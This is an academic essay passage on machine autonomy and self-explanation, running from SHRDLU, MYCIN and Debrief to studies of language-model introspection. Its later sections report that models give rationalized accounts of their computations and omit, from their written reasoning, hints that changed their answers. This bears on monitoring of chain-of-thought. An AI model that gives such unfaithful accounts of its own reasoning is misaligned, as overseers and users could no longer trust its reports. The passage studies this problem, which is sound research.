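Winograd described the computer as a tool with no control over itself, no more independent than a car or a television. He thought it would never handle every unforeseen situation, because it lacked the brain's spontaneous ability to adapt. McCarthy answered that anything may look spontaneous to someone who doesn't understand its mechanism. He added that a programmer had to foresee situations generally enough that the program could deal with ones nobody had foreseen in detail. Winograd also thought it improbable that a computer could ask a question its programmer had not foreseen, but McCarthy commented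 that this "seems not very difficult."

McCarthy's argument was stronger on this point. SHRDLU is a small example, since it combined its procedures into plans that Winograd had not specified.

Winograd and McCarthy also disagreed about promises. Winograd said that a computer could not make one because it was not a member of society. McCarthy replied that a computer might be capable of keeping promises, then corrected himself and said it might be capable of doing what it said it would do. He thereby conceded a difference between the two. A program that always does what it has announced is reliable, but people value a promise partly because the person who makes it could later be tempted to do something else, and SHRDLU would have had no use for promises because it had no temptations.

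### The case for ascribing goals

McCarthy defended using mental language for machines without requiring that they have minds. He wrote that ascribing a belief or desire to a machine was legitimate when it expressed the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helped someone understand the machine, predict its behavior, or repair it. He wanted to ascribe mental qualities one at a time, and he declined in advance to answer the objection that a machine must also do something else before it could have any of them. On this view, someone can say that SHRDLU wanted the red cube clear without also ascribing humor or love to it.

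He proposed conditions to prevent people from ascribing beliefs too freely. A machine's beliefs should change reasonably as it receives new information, and they should usually be consistent. If some beliefs express goals, in the form "It would be good if …", the machine should do what it believes will achieve them. SHRDLU meets these conditions within its small world. It moved the green pyramid because its database recorded that the pyramid was on the cube it needed. If the database had recorded that the pyramid was in the box, SHRDLU would have left it there.

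The philosopher Daniel Dennett made a more radical proposal, which he called the intentional stance. To predict what something will do, a person can work out what beliefs and goals it ought to have in its situation, then assume that it will act rationally on them. A chess player who could not trace all of a program's calculations does this when she expects it to protect its queen. Dennett held that if such predictions work reliably, there is no further fact about whether the program really has beliefs.

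These arguments make a good case that SHRDLU and MYCIN had goals. But the intentional stance works as well on an obedient servant as on a rebellious one, so being able to predict a program's behavior from its goals does not show that it adopted them for reasons of its own. The arguments support executive autonomy but do not settle whether the programs had goal autonomy.

In the 1970s the philosophers Margaret Boden and Aaron Sloman were also willing to explain programs in terms of purposes. They treated self-monitoring, or keeping track of what one is doing, as one component of purposive action. A system that monitors itself can notice when it has stopped making progress and change its plan.

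SHRDLU did surprisingly little monitoring of its own work. Ben-Avi's course notes, *Shrdlu*, explain that its MONITOR component only started the process of understanding a sentence and took over again at the end. It did not receive progress reports or adjust the work of the other parts. Ben-Avi compared the program to a committee of experts that has no chairman and manages only because its task is so narrow. A program with more kinds of knowledge would need real monitoring to stay on course.

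Nothing suggests that SHRDLU consulted its event records to decide whether a plan was going well. HACKER came closer to doing this when it repaired its own programs.

### A simulated pilot explains a missile

All of these programs worked in small steps with a person close by. By the 1990s, researchers were writing agents that had to complete a whole mission alone. One was TacAir-Soar, which flew a simulated fighter plane against simulated enemies. Johnson's *Agents that Learn to Explain Themselves* (1994) described Debrief, an addition that let TacAir-Soar answer questions after a mission, as human pilots do.

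In Johnson's example, the pilot flies a patrol in a loop and picks up an unknown aircraft on its radar. A surveillance plane confirms that the aircraft is hostile. The pilot closes in, destroys it with a missile and resumes its patrol. Debrief then prints a summary of the mission. The user can select any line, such as "I started using my weapons", and ask for an explanation.

Debrief could not easily use any of the methods that earlier programs had used. Over 6,000 rules fired in a typical run, so a complete trace would have been long and full of irrelevant detail. It could not read the rules either. Soar, the system in which Johnson wrote it, does not let a program inspect its own rules, a deliberate restriction that reflects how hard people find it to examine their own memory. Debrief found its reasons by experiment:

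1. During the mission, it stored each decision that the programmer had marked as explainable, along with what had changed in the pilot's working memory since the previous one. From these records it now rebuilds the situation in which the pilot decided to use its weapons.
2. It runs the pilot's decision procedure again in a copy of that situation, without any connection to the flight simulator, and checks that it makes the same decision.
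3. It removes one feature of the situation and runs the procedure again. If the pilot now does something else, that feature mattered.
4. It repeats this for other features and notes what the pilot would have done without each one that mattered.

Seven of these altered runs were enough to explain the decision about weapons. Two showed that the other aircraft mattered, and five identified which facts about it mattered. These facts included that it was hostile, that the rules of engagement allowed an attack, and that the pilot had already chosen a path for the interception. Debrief also reported that in slightly different circumstances the pilot might have flown toward the aircraft to reduce the distance.

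The user could then ask why the pilot believed the rules of engagement allowed an attack. Debrief answered that the aircraft was hostile, that the pilot had identified it electronically, and that the surveillance plane had confirmed the identification.

Debrief also saved what it learned from each experiment. If someone later asked about a similar decision, it could reuse those results and run new trials only where the situation differed.

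Debrief composed its explanations afterward by running the process it was explaining, so they were not rationalizations. Wick and Thompson's reconstructive explainers, by contrast, needed a separate store of knowledge to produce explanations. Debrief could also show what had decided a choice, which SHRDLU's records could not.

The method has a weakness when a decision has more support than it needs. Suppose the pilot will attack if either the surveillance plane or a ground station confirms that an aircraft is hostile, and both have done so. If Debrief removes either confirmation, the other remains and the pilot still attacks, so Debrief would conclude that neither mattered. According to Johnson, Debrief could also miss a reason that consisted of the absence of something, unless the programmer had stored an explicit value such as "unknown".

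Fighter pilots from the US Naval Reserve tried the system. They found the explanations very helpful for checking the artificial pilot's behavior and building confidence in it. They often wanted to know why the artificial pilot believed something, so Johnson added explanations of beliefs. The trials were informal and Johnson gave no figures for them, so they do not show whether the pilots would have caught a bad decision that came with a reasonable explanation.

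The artificial pilot had far more executive autonomy than SHRDLU. It judged whether an aircraft was a threat, selected a path and a missile, and chose when to fire, all while the other aircraft was moving. When Soar could not determine how to proceed, it set up new subgoals. Debrief's experiments are good evidence of this autonomy because they show the decision to attack changing with the pilot's own assessment of the situation. They don't show goal autonomy, because someone else had assigned the patrol and the pilot had no aim of its own to weigh against the mission.

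### Soldiers with no answer to "why?"

The explanations in a later military program focused on the user's commands. *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence System for Small-unit Tactical Behavior* (van Lent, Fisher and Mancuso, 2004) described Full Spectrum Command, a game that trained US Army captains to lead about 120 simulated soldiers in a town. The player gave each platoon a task for each phase of a mission. If the task was to clear a building, the program assigned one squad to secure the perimeter and the rest of the platoon to the assault, then divided the assault by floor and room.

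With so many steps between an order and a soldier's movements, players might feel that their orders had no effect, or blame the program for failures they had caused. Ideally, the explanations would show players, as captains, how their orders had led to what the soldiers did.

The program logged thousands of events, including every shot and every new task. After a mission, the player could replay it, click on a soldier, and choose from five questions about the platoon's mission, progress, organization, number of soldiers, and remaining ammunition. The player could not ask for reasons, such as why the platoon had to secure the perimeter before the assault. The program could not have given one, because it carried out the steps in that order by rote. Van Lent and his colleagues suggested that a future version could plan its behavior from basic principles and record how it did so, much as XPLAIN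 had done for digitalis.

Early versions could also answer questions about squads and smaller teams. Van Lent and colleagues removed those answers, partly because a captain should concentrate on platoons and partly because the answers revealed behavior that did not match Army doctrine. The mismatch was not apparent from watching the soldiers. MYCIN's builders had wanted explanations so that experts could find faults like this one.

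The Army evaluated the game in 2003. Of the soldiers who used it, 60% thought it had high training value and 18% thought it had little or none. The results did not include anything about the explanations.

The simulated soldiers had some executive autonomy, since they returned fire and took cover without orders. They could also drop an order, because every task came with conditions for abandoning it. For example, a unit that had lost too many soldiers would seek cover and report heavy casualties by radio. This could look like a refusal to the player, but the program was following rules the developers had written.

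Both descriptions are accurate, which is a good reason to treat autonomy as a relation, as Castelfranchi did. The unit was autonomous from the player in continuing the attack, but not from the developers. The enemy soldiers were similar, except that their tasks came from the mission's designer.

### Walter's tortoises

Much simpler machines had already shown that a system can act unaided without reporting anything. In 1948 and 1949 in Bristol, the neurophysiologist W. Grey Walter built two wheeled robots, Elmer and Elsie, which he called tortoises. Each had two motors, a light sensor, a switch that closed when its shell hit something, and two vacuum tubes that served as its nervous system.

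A robot tortoise moved toward a moderate light, turned away from a very bright one, and pushed its way around obstacles. When its battery ran low, it became less sensitive to light, so the bright lamp in its hutch no longer repelled it. It went in, recharged, and came out again without being told to. None of the programs that could explain themselves maintained itself in a comparable way.

Walter's tortoise stored no record of where it had been and could not describe the state of its battery. Its closest equivalent to a self-report was a small lamp on its front, which went out whenever the sensor received enough light. In front of a mirror, the tortoise headed for the reflection of its lamp. The lamp then went out, which removed the attraction, so the lamp came on again and the tortoise jigged back and forth. Walter wrote in 1950 that the same behavior in an animal might be accepted as evidence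 of some self-awareness. In the tortoise, it came from a circuit that responded to any light of the right strength and could not distinguish the tortoise's own lamp from another.

MYCIN, by contrast, could report on nearly every rule it had used, but it did nothing until someone started a consultation. Engineers still treat autonomy and the ability to explain conclusions as separate. For example, Molina (2026), in *What Is an Intelligent System?*, lists them as different properties that an intelligent system can have.

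| System | What it decided for itself | Source of its main goal | What it could report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walter's tortoise | Where to go, when to recharge | Walter's wiring | Whether its sensor was receiving enough light |
| SHRDLU | Which blocks to move, and in what order | The user | The purpose of each recorded action |
| MYCIN | Which rules to try and what to ask | Its designers | The rules it had used or rejected |
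| TacAir-Soar with Debrief | How to intercept, when to fire | The assigned mission | What had made a difference to a decision |
| Full Spectrum Command platoon | How to divide up a task, when to take cover | The player | Its task, progress and numbers |

### What would count as evidence

Published criteria of autonomy mostly concern what a system does with its goals. In *Deterministic Autonomous Systems* (1991), Arie Covrigaru and Robert Lindsay argued that an autonomous system must have several top-level goals and be able to select among them, though it doesn't have to create new ones. They held that at least some of these goals should be impossible to complete, such as staying charged. They also argued that a system can meet these criteria even if its behavior is completely determined by its design and circumstances.

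By this standard, the tortoise did better than SHRDLU. It had to keep its battery charged while it ran, and its need for power changed how it responded to light. SHRDLU had one goal at a time and was finished once it had carried out the command. Some people will reject the criteria for this reason, since the tortoise could not represent a goal or consider an alternative. Castelfranchi would require more, because he distinguished between autonomy from other agents and autonomy from immediate stimuli. The tortoise had little autonomy from stimuli, since its response depended only on the light, its shell switch and its battery.

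Neither set of criteria requires a self-report, but a report can suggest what to test. Suppose the heating controller has the thrift described earlier, which grows with the price of gas, and it prints I CHOSE 17 BECAUSE GAS IS EXPENSIVE. Someone could copy the program, as Debrief copied the pilot's situation, and lower the price of gas in the copy. The report is false if the copy still chooses 17, but if the copy chooses 19, the price made a difference.

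The next step would be to have the householder insist on 19 and see whether the controller ever refuses. If it complies when gas is cheap, refuses when gas is very expensive, and complies again when the pipes are about to freeze, it is ranking several goals against one another. That would be some evidence of goal autonomy relative to the householder, regardless of what the program prints.

A skeptic could still object that the programmer set the weight of each goal. To answer this, the controller would need to change those weights itself in response to what happened to it, in ways the programmer had not worked out beforehand. Apter had wanted something similar from Aldous. None of the systems in the table could revise its main goal this way.

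## Self-reports from neural networks and language models, 1990 to 2026

Debrief could not read TacAir-Soar's rules, but a programmer could. Instead of such rules, a neural network has many simple units, each of which multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes on a value that depends on the total. A training procedure, rather than a person, sets the weights by adjusting them repeatedly to bring the network's output closer to the desired one.

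Suppose the householder replaces the heating controller's rules with a network trained on a year's records of when the boiler came on. At 6:10 the network switches the boiler on. The computer could easily store every weight and value behind this decision, which would make a faithful trace with complete coverage. But the trace would be a long list of numbers, with no line for a warm-up rule or a goal of reaching 19 degrees by 7:00, so the householder couldn't use it to find out why the boiler came on.

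### Extracting rules from a trained network

*Rule extraction* is an attempt to supply the missing rules afterwards. *Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward Neural Networks* (2023), a survey, dates this research to the late 1980s. Some methods examine the weights. As an invented example, one unit in the heating network might have three inputs, each of which is 1 if a condition holds and 0 if it doesn't:

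- The room is cold (weight 2.1).
- Someone is at home (weight 1.9).
- It is less than an hour until 7:00 (weight 2.0).

The unit switches the boiler on if the total is above 3.5. One condition alone gives at most 2.1 and any two give at least 3.9, so the unit behaves exactly like the rule "switch on if at least two of these three conditions hold". Rudy Setiono and others developed ways to find rules of this form in trained networks. Finding them is much harder when inputs can take many values and each unit feeds hundreds of others.

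Other methods use only the network's inputs and outputs, not its weights. A researcher runs the network on thousands of combinations of temperature and time, records the outputs, and looks for a short list of IF-THEN rules that would produce the same ones.

Either way, the result can look like MYCIN's rules, but MYCIN ran the rules it displayed and the network never runs the extracted ones. Researchers in this field use "fidelity" to mean how often the rules and the network agree, a weaker requirement than the one Moore and Paris gave that name. Rules that agree with the network in 95 of 100 cases are wrong about the other five, and even in the 95, the network may have reached the same output in a different way. The survey measures how understandable a set of rules is by counting the rules and their conditions. A longer list can match the network more closely, but few people would read a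 thousand rules.

### Human reasons for a game-playing program

In *Rationalization*, Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2017) did not try to describe the underlying process. They worked with Frogger, an arcade game in which the player guides a frog across a busy road and then across a river on floating logs. A program that has learned such a game by trial and error may choose a move because that move has the highest expected reward in the current situation. This explanation is accurate but means little to most people.

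Ehsan and colleagues therefore trained a second network to produce the reasons a human player might give:

1. Twelve people played the game while thinking aloud, then matched their remarks to their moves. This produced 225 pairs.
2. From these pairs, the researchers wrote a grammar that could generate similar remarks for any move in the game.
3. They trained a network of a kind used for translation. Its input was the screen before a move, the move itself and the screen afterward, and its output was a sentence.

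They tested the network on moves it had not seen in training. Its sentences matched the appropriate rule of the grammar 69% to 80% of the time, depending on how crowded the map was. Always choosing the most common kind of remark would have scored 17% to 20%. But a sentence counted as accurate if it suited the situation on the screen, and the network never received the numbers that a game-playing program would use to choose its moves.

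In a second experiment, 53 people watched videos of three robots fetching food in a disguised version of the game. The robots moved identically, but one gave rationalizations, one only announced its moves, and one displayed numbers. The rationalizing robot received the most first-place rankings for satisfaction. One participant wrote that its explanations helped them "get into" its mind, although the network had learned those explanations from human players.

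Ehsan and colleagues wrote that rationalizations "need not accurately reflect the true decision-making process", and suggested adding other methods where people needed accuracy. They claimed that rationalizations were quick to produce, easy for non-experts to understand and more satisfying than the alternatives, and that they should give some insight into what a program was doing. This argument resembles the case for reconstructive explanation, except that a neural network replaces Wick and Thompson's store of expert knowledge.

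A follow-up, *Automated Rationale Generation* (2019), varied how much of the game the second network could see to produce different styles of explanation. The same move could therefore come with two different explanations, even though it was chosen in the same way.

### How Claude added 36 and 59

A large language model is a neural network that writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Its developers first train it on a large amount of human writing, then train it further to give useful answers. When a user asks why it did something, it composes the reply in the same way as any other text, having learned from many explanations that people have given of their own behavior. In this respect it resembles the second network in the Frogger experiment. Unlike that network, it also produced the behavior it is explaining, so its explanation could in principle draw on the activity behind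 that behavior, though only an experiment can show whether it does.

*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), published by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes a case in which a model's explanation did not match its computation. Researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, to add 36 and 59, and it correctly answered 95. When they asked how it got the answer, it described the method taught in schools: 6 and 9 make 15, carry the 1, then 3, 5 and 1 make 9.

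The researchers also traced which parts of the network had contributed to the answer. They found two paths running side by side:

- One path estimated the size of the answer. It combined a number near 36 with a number near 60 and produced a total near 92.
- The other path found the last digit. A number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5.

The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so the two paths together gave the right answer without carrying a 1.

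The researchers tested the last-digit path by changing it. The model also used the part of the network for 6 plus 9 to work out the year of a journal volume, which it gave as 1995. When they replaced that part with the one for 9 plus 9, the year became 1998, as expected if the part supplied the last digit. There was no comparable evidence for the model's own account. Anthropic's explanation was that the model had learned to explain arithmetic by imitating people, but had to develop its own way of doing it. The model's answer was therefore a rationalization, even though the method it described works.

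Some such accounts appear to be accurate. When the same model wrote out its steps for finding the square root of 0.64, the researchers found matching activity for the square root of 64. When it had to find the cosine of a large number, it claimed to have done a calculation, but they found no evidence of one. Not finding a calculation is weaker evidence than finding one, because their method captures only a fraction of what happens in the network. Analyzing even a short prompt also took them hours.

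A language model can answer a far wider range of questions than SHRDLU or MYCIN could. A user can ask about its arithmetic, its choice of a word or its reasons for recommending a book, in almost any phrasing, and the model has little trouble with the pronouns that took van Bergen months of work. But nothing in its design makes its answers faithful. SHRDLU stored the purpose of an action in an event record as it planned the action, and MYCIN translated the rule it was using. When SHRDLU had no record to consult, it printed "I CAN'T ANALYZE HOW", which would have been a better answer than the one Claude gave about the sum.

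A programmer can still trace a language model's actions in the conventional way, for instance by logging every file it opens and every command it runs. Such a log is good evidence of what the model did, but it doesn't contain the model's reasons.

### Written reasoning and hidden hints

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. This often improves the answer. The text looks like a trace, but the model generates it the same way it generates any other text. To test whether it is faithful, researchers can add something to the question that changes the model's answer, then check whether the reasoning mentions it.

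*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an early experiment on models' written reasoning, from 2023, by Miles Turpin and colleagues. They gave models multiple-choice examples in which the first option was always correct. The models then tended to choose the first option for a new question. Their written reasoning supported that option without mentioning its position.

Later experiments used hints. A typical trial has three steps:

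1. The researcher asks a question without a hint, and the model chooses B.
2. The researcher asks it again, adding that a professor believes the answer is D.
3. If the model now chooses D, the researcher checks whether its reasoning acknowledges the professor's opinion.

In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested two models with six kinds of hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had changed its answers only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 models whose weights are public. Across 498 questions, the models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases, and their reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and larger models did not reliably acknowledge hints more often.

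The kind of hint mattered a great deal:

| What the hint told the model | Reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believed this answer | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question gave this answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expected this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone had obtained this answer without authorization | 79.4% |

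These percentages depend heavily on the details of the test. Young's rate for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, almost twice the earlier figure. He suggested that the rate was higher because his hints were more explicit, the model might have been updated, and his standard for an acknowledgment was broader. In the same study, cases were first judged by whether the reasoning relied on the hint. When almost any mention of the hint was counted instead, the overall rate rose to 82.6%, and the rate for Qwen3.5-27B rose from 68.3% to 98.9%.

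Young also used a simple keyword search to compare the models' reasoning with their final answers. About 87.5% of the reasoning mentioned the hint, and about 28.6% of the answers did. He took this as a sign that models suppress the acknowledgment. But the models may have left the hint out of their answers because the prompt instructed them to select exactly one answer and did not ask for an explanation. Either way, a user who sees only the answer would usually not learn about the hint.

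A model that passes this test has acknowledged one influence that the researcher already knew about, and the rest of its reasoning could still be unfaithful. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning on ordinary questions without hints too. For example, a model might answer yes when asked whether river A is longer than river B, and yes again when asked whether B is longer than A, with a different argument each time. Models trained to reason at length were more faithful, but not entirely.

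By late 2026, the leading models could do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which leaves less for these tests to examine. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) also reported that none of the three leading developers published results from a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests.

### Planting a concept and asking about it

Researchers can give language models a kind of test that PARRY never had. A language model has no variable labeled "fear" to reset, but researchers can find a pattern of activity associated with a concept and add it to the network. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey 2026, first released in 2025) tested Claude models this way.

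To find the pattern for "bread", Lindsey recorded the activity at one layer of the network when the prompt was "Tell me about bread", then subtracted the average activity for other words. With three invented numbers in place of the thousands in a real model, the calculation might look like this:

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity for "bread" | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Average for other words | 2 | 1 | 1 |
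| Pattern for bread | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Added to the network at strength 2 | 2 | 0 | 8 |

Lindsey told the model that a researcher might inject a "thought" into its activity, then asked whether the model detected one and what it was about. A reply counted as a success only if the model reported detecting a thought before naming its subject, because otherwise it could have inferred the answer from its own output.

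Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models in the study, succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best settings. In 100 trials without an injected thought, it never reported one. The injected patterns also did not make it answer yes more often to unrelated questions. This is good evidence that some of its reports depended on its internal activity, which no one has shown for its account of how it did a sum. But most trials failed, including one in which Lindsey injected "ocean" and the model denied detecting anything, then added that the ocean was calm. Successful replies often included details that the experiment could not check, such as how intense the thought felt.

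Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the test on two large public models with 821 concepts. At the best layer, Qwen3-235B reported an injection in 53.9% of its coherent replies, and Llama 3.1 405B did so in 31.7%. Neither model reported an injection in the trials without one. But they named the right concept in no more than 14% of replies at any layer. When Qwen named a wrong concept, it chose "apple" 74.8% of the time. Lederman and Mahowald concluded that the models could detect that something was unusual but could not reliably identify it, and then made up the rest.

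They also asked Qwen absurd questions, such as whether it detected Donald Trump injecting thoughts into a cow. At one setting, it answered yes to that question in 16.3% of coherent replies. It answered yes more often to the real question, so a general tendency to agree may explain part of the result but not all of it.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, raised the more serious objection that a model could pass Lindsey's test by noticing anything odd, even if it could not tell that the oddity was in its own activity. They added trials with no injection, in which they instead told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, which had reproduced Lindsey's result, often reported these as injections too. The models still could not reliably tell the two cases apart when given "the prompt was manipulated" as a third choice.

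Singh and colleagues pointed out that a simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever total activity passed some threshold. The report would be accurate but would involve no more self-examination than a thermostat. They contrasted this with the kind of reflection that 3-Lisp allowed. They concluded only that the test does not show this ability in language models, not that the models lack it. They also could not test Lindsey's Claude models in the same way.

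*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) examined how Gemma3-27B, a Google model, detects an injection. Some parts of the network respond to many kinds of disturbance and suppress other parts that would otherwise make the model answer no. Naming the injected concept depends mostly on separate parts in later layers, which fits Lederman and Mahowald's finding. This mechanism is more complicated than a single threshold, but it could still be a detector of anything unusual.

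The same study found that training affects what a model reports. Before Gemma's developers trained it as an assistant, it reported an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there was one. The assistant version made no false reports, but at a low injection strength it detected only 10.8% of injections. When researchers removed the model's learned tendency to refuse requests, it detected 63.8% and falsely reported one in 7.3% of trials without an injection. Gemma also detected fewer injections when the researchers required a rigid answer format, although the larger Qwen3-235B could still detect them. A model's denial may therefore reflect its training or the form of the question more than its internal state.

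Tests without injections have also given mixed results. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes a model that researchers trained to predict its own behavior in imagined situations. It predicted this behavior better than a second model trained on records of it, which suggests that the first model had some information the records lacked. In another study, however, models' statements about whether sentences were grammatical matched their own internal probabilities no better than they matched those of other models.

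In November 2026, *All Quiet on the Neural Front* reported a version of the test that used a pattern associated with pain. The pattern changed a model's behavior, and researchers could still detect it at the point in the network where the model formed its answer. They could also train the model to name the pattern without error. Without that training, asking the model about its state produced no more reports of pain than matched controls did, apart from one excess of 2.2 percentage points. The experiment shows that a state can affect a model's behavior without appearing in its reports, even when the model can learn to report it. It does not show that the model felt anything.
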